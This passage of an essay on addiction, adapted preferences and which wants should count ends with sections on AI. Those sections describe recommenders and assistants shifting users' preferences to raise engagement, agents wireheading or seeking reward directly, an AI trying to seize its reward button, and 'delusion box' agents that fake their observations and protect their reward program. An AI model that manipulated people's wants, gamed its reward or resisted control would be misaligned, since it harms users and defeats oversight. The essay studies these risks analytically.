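Khoo (2020), in *Have we reproduced Rat Park?*, concludes that nobody has successfully repeated the original experiments, but that many other experiments support the general idea, with exceptions that depend on the drug and on the animals' genes, age and sex. In a recent supporting study, *Environmental Enrichment Attenuates Fentanyl-Seeking Behavior and Protects against Stress-Induced Reinstatement*, Higginbotham, Dearman and colleagues (2026) kept all their rats alone but gave some of them a changing set of new objects. Those rats learnt to take fentanyl as readily as the others, but then took less of it and were less likely to go back to seeking it under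 stress. Company can't explain the difference, because none of the rats had any.

### Sweet water or cocaine

Rats in Rat Park could drink morphine without giving up the company of other rats. Other researchers made rats choose between a drug and another reward. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) offered rats a choice between two levers eight times a day. One lever gave an injection of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day, the rats tried both levers twice before choosing, so they knew what each one gave.

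Of the rats tested, 94% preferred saccharin to cocaine. Neither a sixfold increase in the cocaine dose nor a history of heavy use changed this preference. Eleven rats had been able to take cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, and their daily intake had risen from about 7 mg to 26 mg. When saccharin became available, none of them ended up preferring cocaine.

Ten other rats had only the cocaine lever for an hour before the choices began. They took cocaine steadily for that hour, then switched abruptly to saccharin. They still wanted cocaine but wanted saccharin more, and presumably would have gone back to cocaine if the saccharin had run out. *From concepts to treatment*, a conversation between a researcher and a clinician, asks whether animals in standard experiments are compulsive at all, or merely have nothing else to do.

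The rats in these experiments gave up very little by choosing saccharin, because they had another chance to take cocaine ten minutes later. People also rarely face a choice between a drug and something as quick and reliable as sweet water. The alternatives that matter to them, such as keeping a job, bring rewards slowly and may not bring any.

### Company or drugs

Marco Venniro and colleagues replaced the sweet water with a door that opened onto another rat. Rats chose company over the drug more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by NIDA, the American drug research institute whose scientists ran the study. The paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), reports that this held for both sexes and for rats with high scores on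 a test modelled on the human diagnosis of addiction. The rats chose company less often if the door opened late or if they also got a shock.

Alcohol gave the opposite result. Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022), in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. The researchers then tried unfamiliar partners and kept some rats alone for weeks. Isolation made the rats work harder for company, but they still chose alcohol over it about 96% of the time.

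The researchers also increased the number of lever presses required for alcohol while keeping company at two. The isolated rats lost their preference for alcohol only when it required 28 presses, and rats that lived in groups still chose alcohol at 32, though they finished fewer trials. In earlier work by the same group, only about 15% of rats of this strain chose alcohol over saccharin. So these rats seem to rank saccharin above alcohol and alcohol above company, while Venniro's rats, a different strain, ranked company above heroin. Whether an animal prefers an alternative to a drug depends on the drug, the alternative and the animal.

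Company can also increase drug use. *The positive reinforcing effects of cocaine and opposite-sex social contact* notes a recurring finding that animals take more of a drug when a partner is also taking it, and less when the partner isn't. The soldiers had moved from friends who smoked heroin to families who were appalled by it.

### How places and cues bring drug seeking back

In the café example, the learner updated its value for the door only by walking through it. A newcomer who leaves town keeps the old value, however many years pass, because nothing corrects it. Likewise, a drug user who spends six months in a hospital learns that the hospital has no drugs but nothing new about his own street, so when he goes home, everything there still predicts the drug.

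Experiments on what psychologists call renewal support this. Crombag and Shaham (2002), in *Renewal of drug seeking by contextual cues after prolonged extinction in rats*, trained rats to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine in one kind of chamber. They then put the rats in a different-looking chamber, where the lever delivered nothing, and the rats eventually almost stopped pressing. Back in the first chamber, the rats started pressing again, although the lever still gave no drug. They had learnt mainly that pressing was useless in the second chamber.

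This may explain much of the gap between the soldiers, who left their cues in Vietnam, and the Lexington patients, who went back to theirs. It can't fully explain the gap, since the patients had also used heroin for longer and mostly by injection. But cues seem to matter in people generally. Robinson and Berridge cite a pooled analysis in which a one-unit increase in measures of cue exposure and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse.

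Abstinence alone can make craving worse. In Venniro's study, some rats had their methamphetamine taken away. On the first day, females pressed about 25 times in half an hour for the missing drug and males about 15 times. By day 15, females pressed about 38 times and males about 35. Researchers call this increase "incubation of craving". The café model doesn't predict it, because an estimate that isn't updated shouldn't change. Sensitization, which also outlasts the drug, is one possible cause.

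Rats that had given up methamphetamine by choosing company pressed about 20 times on both days. They pressed slightly more on day 45, but the researchers found no sign of incubation. This is the best evidence in the animal studies that an alternative can weaken the desire for a drug, and not only be chosen over it. But having something pleasant to do during abstinence isn't enough. In *Exposure to sucrose during periods of withdrawal does not reduce cocaine-seeking behavior*, rats drank sugar water avidly during 30 days without cocaine, then sought cocaine as much as rats that had drunk only water. Perhaps the alternative has to be available in the same place as the drug, so that the animal repeatedly encounters the drug's cues and does something else. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different drugs and different alternatives.

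### Paying people not to use

Clinics can deliberately offer an alternative to drugs. In contingency management, patients earn vouchers or prizes for clean drug tests. In a scheme that the psychologist Stephen Higgins developed for cocaine users, the first clean test earned $2.50 and each consecutive one earned $1.25 more than the last, with bonuses for longer runs. The thirteenth clean test in a row was worth $17.50. A positive test reset the value to $2.50, so a slip cost more the longer someone had stayed clean.

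Higgins and colleagues (1994), in *Incentives improve outcome in outpatient behavioral treatment of cocaine dependence*, randomly assigned 40 patients to counselling with or without vouchers. With vouchers, 75% stayed for the full 24 weeks, compared with 40% without. Patients' longest cocaine-free stretch averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6 weeks without.

Many people who had lost jobs and marriages to cocaine stopped using it for a while in exchange for vouchers worth a few dollars a day. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they couldn't help themselves, but it doesn't show that they wanted cocaine any less. A voucher arrives within minutes of a negative drug test, whereas a saved marriage is years away, so a small payment can be enough to get someone with a strong present bias to stop.

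If vouchers only outweigh the desire to use, people should start using again when the payments end, and many do. *Long-term efficacy of contingency management treatment* (Ginley et al., 2021) pooled 23 trials that retested patients up to a year after treatment. The odds of a clean test were about 22% higher for people who had received incentives than for those who had received other treatment. Some of the benefit lasts, but it is much smaller than during the payments. *What does a dollar mean to you?* hypothesizes that tying the payments to things a patient already values, such as family, may help because those rewards could continue after the payments end.

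### Turning down the want

Vouchers reward people for not using a drug but don't make the drug less attractive. Some medicines may make it less attractive. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone, reduce appetite in people with diabetes or obesity, and some patients also reported losing interest in alcohol.

Hendershot and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 people who weren't seeking treatment nine weeks of low-dose semaglutide or placebo. At the end, those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory session where alcohol was freely available. In daily life they reported less craving and fewer drinks per drinking day, but they didn't drink on fewer days. Among the small number who smoked, those on semaglutide also cut down more on cigarettes.

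Nothing else in these people's lives had changed, so the drug probably reduced how much they wanted alcohol, at least once they had started drinking. But semaglutide can also cause nausea, and someone who feels slightly sick may drink less without any change in their longer-term wants. An earlier six-month trial of a related drug in 127 patients, *Exenatide once weekly for alcohol use disorder* (Klausen et al., 2022), found no overall reduction in heavy drinking days compared with placebo. An exploratory analysis did suggest a benefit in patients with obesity. The nine-week semaglutide trial also can't show whether the desire for alcohol returns when the injections stop, as appetite for food generally does.

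Brain injuries have had a more dramatic effect on some smokers. *Damage to the Insula Disrupts Addiction to Cigarette Smoking* (Naqvi et al., 2007) reports on 69 people who smoked when a stroke or other injury damaged their brains. Nineteen had damage that included the insula, a region that tracks the state of the body. Thirteen of them quit, and 12 did so immediately, easily, and without relapsing or feeling an urge to smoke. One man with insula damage said that his body had forgotten the urge. Among the 50 patients whose insula was undamaged, 19 quit, but only four of them as easily.

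Fear after a stroke and doctors' advice to stop smoking probably don't explain why some patients quit effortlessly, because patients with damage outside the insula had been through much the same thing, and most of those who quit still had to struggle. However, the groups were small, and the patients were recalling how they had felt, often years later. *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit* (Joutsa et al., 2022) looked at 129 smokers with brain damage, 34 of whom had quit effortlessly. Those 34 had injuries in many different places, including the insula, but the injuries shared a connection to the same brain network.

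### Gone, outweighed or dormant

Someone who has stopped using a drug may no longer want it, may want it less than something else, or may want it only when a cue revives the desire. People in these three states behave alike until their circumstances change. If the desire is outweighed by an alternative, it should show as soon as that alternative disappears, even in a new town without the old cues. If the desire is dormant, returning to a place where the person used the drug may revive it, even if their life is going well. If the desire is gone, neither losing the alternative nor encountering the old cues should make much difference.

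The smokers with brain damage are the clearest cases of people who stopped wanting a drug, since they went on living in the same homes with the same cues. Some of the veterans probably stopped wanting heroin too, because a tenth of all the men tried it again at home and few became addicted. The same may be true of many people in household surveys who were dependent in their twenties and haven't thought about it in years, although the surveys mostly asked about symptoms, not wants.

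Outweighing best describes the rats that gave up cocaine for saccharin and most patients who stay clean for vouchers. It also fits the veterans who avoided heroin because they feared arrest. Parole may have worked the same way on the Lexington patients.

The evidence for dormant wants is strongest for people who used heavily for a long time and then return to the places where they used. *Predictors of Relapse after Inpatient Opioid Detoxification during 1-Year Follow-Up* followed 466 men after they left hospital. Many of those who relapsed within the year were probably long-term heavy users who had returned to such places. But men who still had cravings on the day they left were more likely to relapse, so for some of them the want had never been dormant.

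The man on opioids has used them for two years, longer than most of the soldiers had used heroin, and he has used them in the town where he lives. If he took a job two hundred miles away and felt no urge for a year, he could reasonably think he was cured. A weekend at his old house would be a better test, because being back there could bring the urge back.

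## Which wants should count after circumstances have changed them

If the man on opioids goes back to his old house and the urge returns, the people who care about him have to decide which of his wants to act on. That evening he wants the drug, that morning he wanted never to touch it again, and before he hurt his back he had no view about it. The would-be pilot raises the same problem in a milder form. Suppose her airline is reviewing its eyesight rule and asks how the rule affects her. Before she adapted, it kept her from the job she wanted most. Now she would rather be an engineer, so the rule seems to do her no harm.

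Elster studied such cases to challenge the version of utilitarianism in which the best policy is the one that best satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the fox from the grapes does no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects never to get them. *Sour grapes* argues that his low opinion of them can therefore hardly justify keeping them from him.

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that preferring something is different from longing for it. A preference is a disposition to choose, given the relevant information, and people can have one without feeling it or knowing about it. The fox jumps for the grapes as soon as he can reach them, so he preferred them all along. He ranks having the grapes first, going without and not minding second, and going without and minding third. He moved from third to second by talking himself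 out of his longing, which was sensible, but he would still be better off with the grapes. Baber compares him to a dieter who has stopped craving cheese but would eat it at once if it stopped being fattening.

This answers Elster in the cases Breakey describes, where someone still wants what they scorn. It doesn't help with a fox whose preferences have really changed and who would leave ripe grapes even within reach. Baber accepts that such cases exist but thinks they are rarer than most writers suppose.

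### People who have learnt to want little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply Elster's problem to poverty. People who have gone without for years may stop wanting more, because constant frustration is hard to bear. A government that asked only whether they were satisfied would conclude they needed little. Sen and Nussbaum think it should ask what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly or learn to read. They call these abilities capabilities.

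Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme tried to raise their awareness. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned, had no chance of promotion, and didn't complain. To Nussbaum, Jayamma seemed not to see herself as a person with rights that someone could violate.

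Baber finds this speculative. In Baber's view, Jayamma saw how things went for other women like her and reasonably concluded that getting upset would be a waste of energy. She would take a better job if anyone offered one. The village women likewise preferred clean water from the start and only needed to learn that they could get it, as in the case of Tom and his closed bridge. Their protests fit either account, since the programme could have both told them what was available and changed what they thought they deserved. Asking them beforehand whether they would use a tap if someone installed one would have helped to distinguish the two accounts. There is a good case for installing the tap on either account, but the disagreement matters more for whether a government should also try to change people's minds.

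Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation. A child who gives up wishing to fly like a bird avoids a lifetime of frustration. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) explains that Nussbaum distinguishes the child from the village women by appealing to a list of central goods that everyone has a right to. That list entitles the women to clean water but doesn't entitle the child to wings.

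### Flourishing or options

A list of this kind may be unfair to people who sincerely reject something on it. Nussbaum wants governments to offer opportunities and leave people free to turn them down, so a nun could still give up property and marriage. Terlazzo agrees that this respects people's ability to live by their own convictions. But a state still fails to respect those convictions if it officially classes them as a symptom of deprivation, because it refuses to recognise them as worth having.

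The philosopher Serene Khader keeps the idea of a good life but makes it vaguer and gives the people concerned a say in it. On her account, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and might well change once the person has thought it over and experienced something better. The mechanism that produced the preference doesn't matter, so it needn't be unconscious or irrational. She thinks aid workers should discuss with people what flourishing would mean for them, instead of arriving with a finished list.

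Khader also warns outsiders against seeing adaptation where there is none. They may take a choice between bad options for a real preference. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV because she could lose her income and her safety if she refused her husband. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. The HIV case is a good reason for caution, because the woman needs better options and nothing is wrong with how she ranks the outcomes.

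In Terlazzo's own later account, a preference counts as someone's own, whatever its content, if it has survived reflection while they had other options worth having. The nun's preference passes if she could have married or had a career and thought about both. Jayamma's acceptance of her job would not pass, because she had nothing better to compare it with. This approach avoids telling people which lives are good, though somebody still has to judge which options are worth having. It also accepts some very harmful preferences, as long as the person had good alternatives and considered them.

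### In defence of adapted wants

Breakey points out that people gain a lot by giving up a hopeless wish. They avoid disappointment, worry and the discomfort of wanting, and they stop spending effort that their other goals need. Donald Bruckner, whose work Breakey draws on, argues that an adapted preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, regardless of how they came to have it.

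Breakey uses the example of Amy to show why how a want arose may matter less than Elster thought. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practise tennis relentlessly when she was a child. As an adult, she is free of them and loves the game. Forbidding her to play because of how she came to love it would only harm her again.

Bruckner's test works well for Amy, who knows what life without tennis would be like, but less well for someone who has never known anything better and might endorse her situation for that reason. Breakey would be cautious about giving adapted preferences certain political roles, even when they are a sound guide for the person who has them. His caution seems right for the would-be pilot. At thirty she can reasonably plan her life around engineering, but the airline shouldn't cite her contentment as a reason to keep its rule.

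People may also be unable to adapt to some circumstances. Breakey notes that people who are powerless in most parts of their lives tend to stay unhappy and stop trying, which psychologists call learned helplessness. If so, some control over one's life may be a need and not just a want, and it would be a mistake to read their passivity as satisfaction.

*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey 2018) argues that if the usual examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Imagine two women who can't read and don't mind. One longed to go to school as a girl and gave up when her parents refused, while the other never thought about it. Only the first has adapted, but their situations seem equally bad. And the child who stopped wishing to fly has adapted without anything being wrong. Adaptation therefore doesn't seem to be what makes a life go badly, but it can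 still affect what we can infer from someone's contentment. If the first woman stopped wanting school because it was closed to her, her contentment isn't evidence that being kept out was harmless.

Distrusting adapted wants can also do harm. Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that the dismissal assumes disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute. One could use the same reasoning to dismiss a gay man's contentment as adaptation to something he can't change. The patients with permanent colostomies grew more satisfied over six months, and it would be arrogant to tell them they were wrong.

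### Willing and unwilling addicts

These tests give odd results for addiction. The man's want for opioids is clearly bad for his flourishing, but he acquired it while he had a trade and two children, and Khader has worse conditions in mind. On Terlazzo's account the want might count as his own, because he had good alternatives and may have thought about them. Both accounts were designed for people with too few options, but addiction can also change what people with many options want.

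Asking which wants a person would endorse is more promising. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed this idea in 1971 with two imaginary addicts whose cravings are equally strong. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, it is as if an outside force had moved him. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict can be responsible for taking the drug, even though the craving would have made him take it anyway. He contrasts both addicts with a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

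On this view, a want is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection. This clearly supports keeping the drug from the unwilling addict, because doing so helps him do what he wants. He may well pay to put it out of his reach himself. The view also seems to imply that the willing addict should be left alone.

But circumstances can change what people endorse as well as what they want. Friedman's obedient wife was brought up to disapprove of her own reluctance to wash the dishes, so she passes the test only when she obeys. Asking whether she endorses her disapproval doesn't solve the problem, because her upbringing could have shaped that endorsement too. Likewise, the willing addict may approve of his craving because he has been on the drug for two years, and an AI system trained to be content might endorse its contentment. Colburn asks whether a person would keep an attitude after learning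 where it came from. That would identify some of these cases, but the wife may know exactly how her parents raised her and be grateful to them.

One could ask the willing addict again, after six months without the drug, whether he endorses his craving. If he then rejected it, we would still need a reason to trust his sober judgment over his earlier one. Some reasons are plausible, such as that he is no longer in withdrawal and can compare both ways of living, but none of them comes from the idea of endorsement itself.

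### When a helper can change the wants

Choosing between a person's earlier and later selves is harder when the helper's own actions shape the later self. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI assistants and recommender systems. In the usual reinforcement learning model, one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which cover a person's preferences and any beliefs and moods that affect their judgement. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The probabilities of the next state and the next θ depend on the current state, the current θ and the system's action, so the system can change how the person will judge its later actions.

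In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob and the conspiracy theorist Bob each have a view about both actions, whichever outlook he has when the system acts.

| | Original Bob's score | Conspiracy theorist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
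| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

The designer has to choose which scores to add up. With s for the state of the world and a for the action, the three simplest objectives are:

- Initial wants: the sum of R_θ₀(s, a) over all rounds, using Bob's outlook at the start.
- Current wants: the sum of R_θₜ(s, a), using his outlook at the beginning of each round.
- Final wants: the sum of R_θ_H(s, a), using his outlook after the last round, H.

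Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook and there are three rounds.

| Objective | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Initial wants | 30 | −300 |
| Current wants | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final wants | 30 | 300 |

Under current wants, the system accepts Bob's displeasure in the first round in return for his enthusiasm later. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two sets of wants and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring it about. Using final wants is worse still, because the system has reason to convert Bob even when there is only one round. Converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, since only the wants he ends up with count towards the score.

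Serving Bob's initial wants seems to protect him only because he wasn't a conspiracy theorist at the start. If he already is one when the system learns his wants, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Serving people's initial wants can also make them stop wanting those things. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

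Real systems resemble all three. Recommenders that maximise clicks over the long run score each click by what the user wants at the time. A system trained on a model of people's preferences that was learnt once and never updated is closer to using initial wants. Chatbots are often trained on people's ratings of answers they have already read, which is closer to using final wants and can reward flattery.

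Most readers will feel that the original Bob should decide. Carroll and colleagues therefore tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she is tired. Here many people would side with the changed Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can favour both the original Bob and the changed Diana, because the two cases are mathematically the same. One could also tell a third story in which the system supplies opioids.

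### Five more ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues examine five other objectives, and all of them have problems.

A designer could make the system look only one step ahead, so that it gains nothing from changing later wants. Bob would then be safe if the system scored outcomes by his current wants, since converting him gets −100 in the first round. But a short-sighted system will still use clickbait, which pleases users now and leaves them disillusioned later. It also can't do anything useful that takes several steps.

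Another option is to judge each round by the wants the person would have had by then without the system. This allows for people growing up or changing their minds, but it gives the system no credit for helping them change for the better, and Derek still ends up a poet. A stricter version forbids the system to alter how wants develop at all, which leaves it with nothing to do in most of the examples.

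A designer could also pick one set of wants as the right one. The results will be good if the choice is good, but the designer can't use the objective to make that choice.

The last proposal, the researchers' own, permits a plan only if the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing, whichever of the possible sets of wants they came to have. Among the permitted plans, the system picks one that it can't improve for one set of wants without making it worse for another. This would allow a tutor to change a student's interests if the student would approve both before and after. For Bob and Diana it permits only inaction, because the original person would consider any conspiracy theory or nudge worse than doing nothing. It would probably also rule out helping a willing addict quit, since the addict would object.

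### Recommenders that leave people's tastes alone

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier tried to build a recommender that changes users' preferences less. They trained a model on records of what a recommender had shown users and what the users chose. The model inferred users' preferences and predicted how a different recommender would change them, before it was deployed. The researchers then penalised recommenders for moving preferences away from two reference points, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed if shown items at random (a rough stand-in for having no recommender).

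The users were simulated, and their tastes changed according to a version of Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen preferences, in which people drift towards outlooks that suit what they expect to get. The table shows each run's total score for how well the recommended items matched each of three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items |
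|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by driving users' tastes towards one spot, where their choices were easier to predict. What users then consumed had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalties largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Results were similar when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, as a company would have to do in practice.

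Unsurprisingly, the recommender does well on measures it was trained to improve, and the researchers set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. The useful result is that researchers can estimate the drift in advance from ordinary records, at least for simulated users whose way of choosing is roughly known. Estimating the drift doesn't settle whether it is bad. A recommender with these penalties would be slow to help someone whose tastes were already ruining their life.

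### Rules for changing what people want

Some recent proposals accept that AI systems will change people's wants and try to regulate how they do so. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) suggests that a system should act on its best estimate of what serves a person's well-being, within five constraints.

- It should not set people's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
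- People should still approve of what happened when they look back at the end.
- Their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Their factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The second constraint has the same weakness as final wants, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. But the fourth could distinguish Bob from Diana by using a fact that the scores left out, since conspiracy theories usually leave people with false beliefs and exercise doesn't. The fifth could count against supplying opioids, which tend to narrow a person's future even when he knows all the facts. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is a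 poor guide in cases such as addiction, where that path is harmful. They leave open how to measure most of these things and where to set the limits, so nobody could yet apply the proposal to a real system.

Too little change can also be a problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. People's values move towards what their circumstances call for, but also towards the assistant's estimate of those values, which may be out of date. Suppose someone's values are at 0 when circumstances change to call for 10. If the values close a fifth of the gap at each step, they reach 6.7 after five steps. Now suppose the person has an assistant whose estimate is still 0, and which at each step also pulls the values halfway back towards that estimate. If the assistant never updates its estimate,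 the values level off at about 2.9. If it corrects a tenth of its error at each step, they reach 3.3 after five steps and continue towards 10.

People in the model also use an assistant more when it matches their values, so the person and the assistant can both fall behind without the person noticing. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should keep adapting. However, their model assumes that there is a best set of values for the circumstances, and nobody has agreed on one for Bob and Diana.

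One compromise is to give some weight to the wants of every self. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. In Bob's case, let w be the weight on his original wants and 1 − w the weight on the wants he would have as a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing then scores 10w − 100(1 − w) per round, and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100w + 100(1 − w). The system leaves him alone only if w is above about 0.65, so with equal weights it converts him. It also seems strange to give the conspiracy theorist's wants any weight, since he will exist only if the system creates him.

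Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think an AI system should aim to follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy preferences. They think everyone affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. We judge doctors in roughly this way. When the man on opioids asks for a larger prescription, a good doctor follows professional rules about pain, consent and harm, rather than simply obeying him or calculating which of his selves should win. But people who have learnt to expect little may agree to standards that give them little. Before the programme arrived, the women in Andhra Pradesh might not have thought to mention water if someone had asked them to help draw up rules for their local government.

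## Artificial learners that find a shortcut to reward

The systems that converted Bob and nudged Diana changed what people wanted. An AI system that learns from reward may also find a shortcut to it, and its own goals can then differ from what its designers intended. The closest parallel to addiction is wireheading, in which an agent acts directly on its reward signal, or on the inputs to that signal, instead of doing its task. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to press a bar that sent current into their brains.

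### Whether reward becomes the goal

An agent will go out of its way to wirehead only if it pursues reward, and Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent need not pursue reward. When someone eats pizza with friends, the brain's reward signal strengthens whatever thoughts led to the pizza, such as the thought that the shop is nearby. It strengthens an interest in the signal itself only if the person was already thinking about the signal.

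Turner points out that people can know cocaine would be rewarding and still avoid it. Value iteration is one of the algorithms that couldn't do this. It keeps a table of every possible situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. Suppose cocaine is worth 1,000, it is 300 steps away, and each step reduces the value by 1%. The cocaine alone then gives the agent's present situation a value of about 1,000 × 0.99³⁰⁰ = 49. If the best thing nearby is a coffee worth 10, the agent sets off for the cocaine. But value iteration needs the table to include the cocaine and its reward. A learner that has to discover rewards for itself would have to try cocaine first, and Turner thinks any agent that tried everything once would soon die.

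An agent may also have a reason to avoid the shortcut. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot might work out that pressing its own reward button would strengthen its tendency to press it, and that it would then put away less rubbish, which is a bad result given its current goal.

Turner concedes that a robot that hits the button by accident early in training could get hooked, so trainers should keep the button away until the robot can foresee the effects, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. Turner also concedes that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure. That looks like seeking reward, although Robinson and Berridge's work suggests that pleasure may not be the same as the brain's learning signal.

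The essay is about algorithms that don't plan. Many planning agents use a model of the world to find the course of action with the most predicted reward, so reward is their goal by design. Critics add that even the simpler algorithms can produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose a network learns to pull the left of two levers because only that one gives reward, and then the levers swap. A network with no memory keeps pulling the left lever. A network that receives its recent rewards as input, and was trained with frequent swaps, switches after a few failures without further training. It has learnt to follow the reward. This doesn't show that it would choose reward over its task, because getting reward is the task in this game.

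More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. For a robot that trains only on rubbish, an interest in rubbish works as well as an interest in reward. If it also trains on mazes and sonnets, the interest in rubbish helps with only one task in three, while the interest in reward helps with all of them. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model from 2026, finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) similarly argues that tracking the grader is useful under almost any reward. Turner's essay accepts that broad training could have this effect, but argues that it selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the various tasks.

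### Trying the button

Steven Byrnes, who writes about future AI systems that would learn much as brains do, takes a position between these two. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he argues that an agent that plans ahead generally has goals, but that maximising its reward signal is usually not one of them, because the agent judges plans by the values it has already learnt.

Suppose a household robot assigns a tidy room a value of 10. It predicts that pressing a red button would give it a reward of 100, but it has never experienced this, so its learnt value for the button is 0. A planner that ranked plans by predicted reward would press the button, but this robot ranks them by learnt value, so it tidies the room. Then a visitor accidentally leans on the button, and the robot receives the reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the button's learnt value rises to 50, and the robot's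 plans now include getting someone to press it, even though its predictions about the button haven't changed.

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes compares an AI system's reward button to a drug. People get addicted by taking a drug, not by learning that it exists, and an AI system would likewise need a few "hits" of its button. A few would be enough, just as one delicious meal is enough to get a person to book a table at the same restaurant and work out which bus to take when the road is closed. Byrnes adds that the agent should see the button go down just before the reward arrives, so that it learns to value the button, and that its other sources of reward must be weaker.

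Byrnes discusses deliberately getting an AI system hooked on button presses, so that people could offer them in return for work. He calls this a terrible plan because a capable system would try to seize the button. One reader objected that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, so an AI system might try to remove its interest in the button. Byrnes replied that this wish comes from people's other drives, and that the plan he described would first remove any competing drives from the AI system. On this view, Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to stop wanting the drug because he still cares about other things.

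The argument fits the man on opioids, who presumably knew that people enjoy them long before he hurt his back. It also fits Rossi's mice, which worked for the laser only after they had felt its effects. But Byrnes is reasoning about machines that nobody has built, and the robot might not start by valuing an untried button at 0. If it had enjoyed other red buttons, it might value this one highly before trying it.

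### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied idealised planners that rank plans by predicted reward. They imagined a device called a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the world and can replace anything the agent observes. The agent writes the box's program.

An agent whose reward is part of what it observes can tell the box to report the maximum reward, 1, forever. This is worth doing if the agent is confident enough that the box exists. If it gives this a probability of P, using the box is worth at least P per step. Suppose the agent would earn an average of r̄ per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it, and at most 1 if there is no box. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) per step, so using it is better when P is above 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

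Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box too. One seeks a goal defined by what it observes, so it would feed itself observations that look like success. The other tries to predict its observations, so it would feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would mostly leave the box alone, because it can't learn anything about the world outside from its own program.

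Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeking agent can still reason and gather information while its reward stays at the maximum. This makes it less like a drug user than the other two agents, which have to blind themselves to the world. If the world can also damage its program, the reward-seeking agent behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and all it has left to do is protect the program that collects it.

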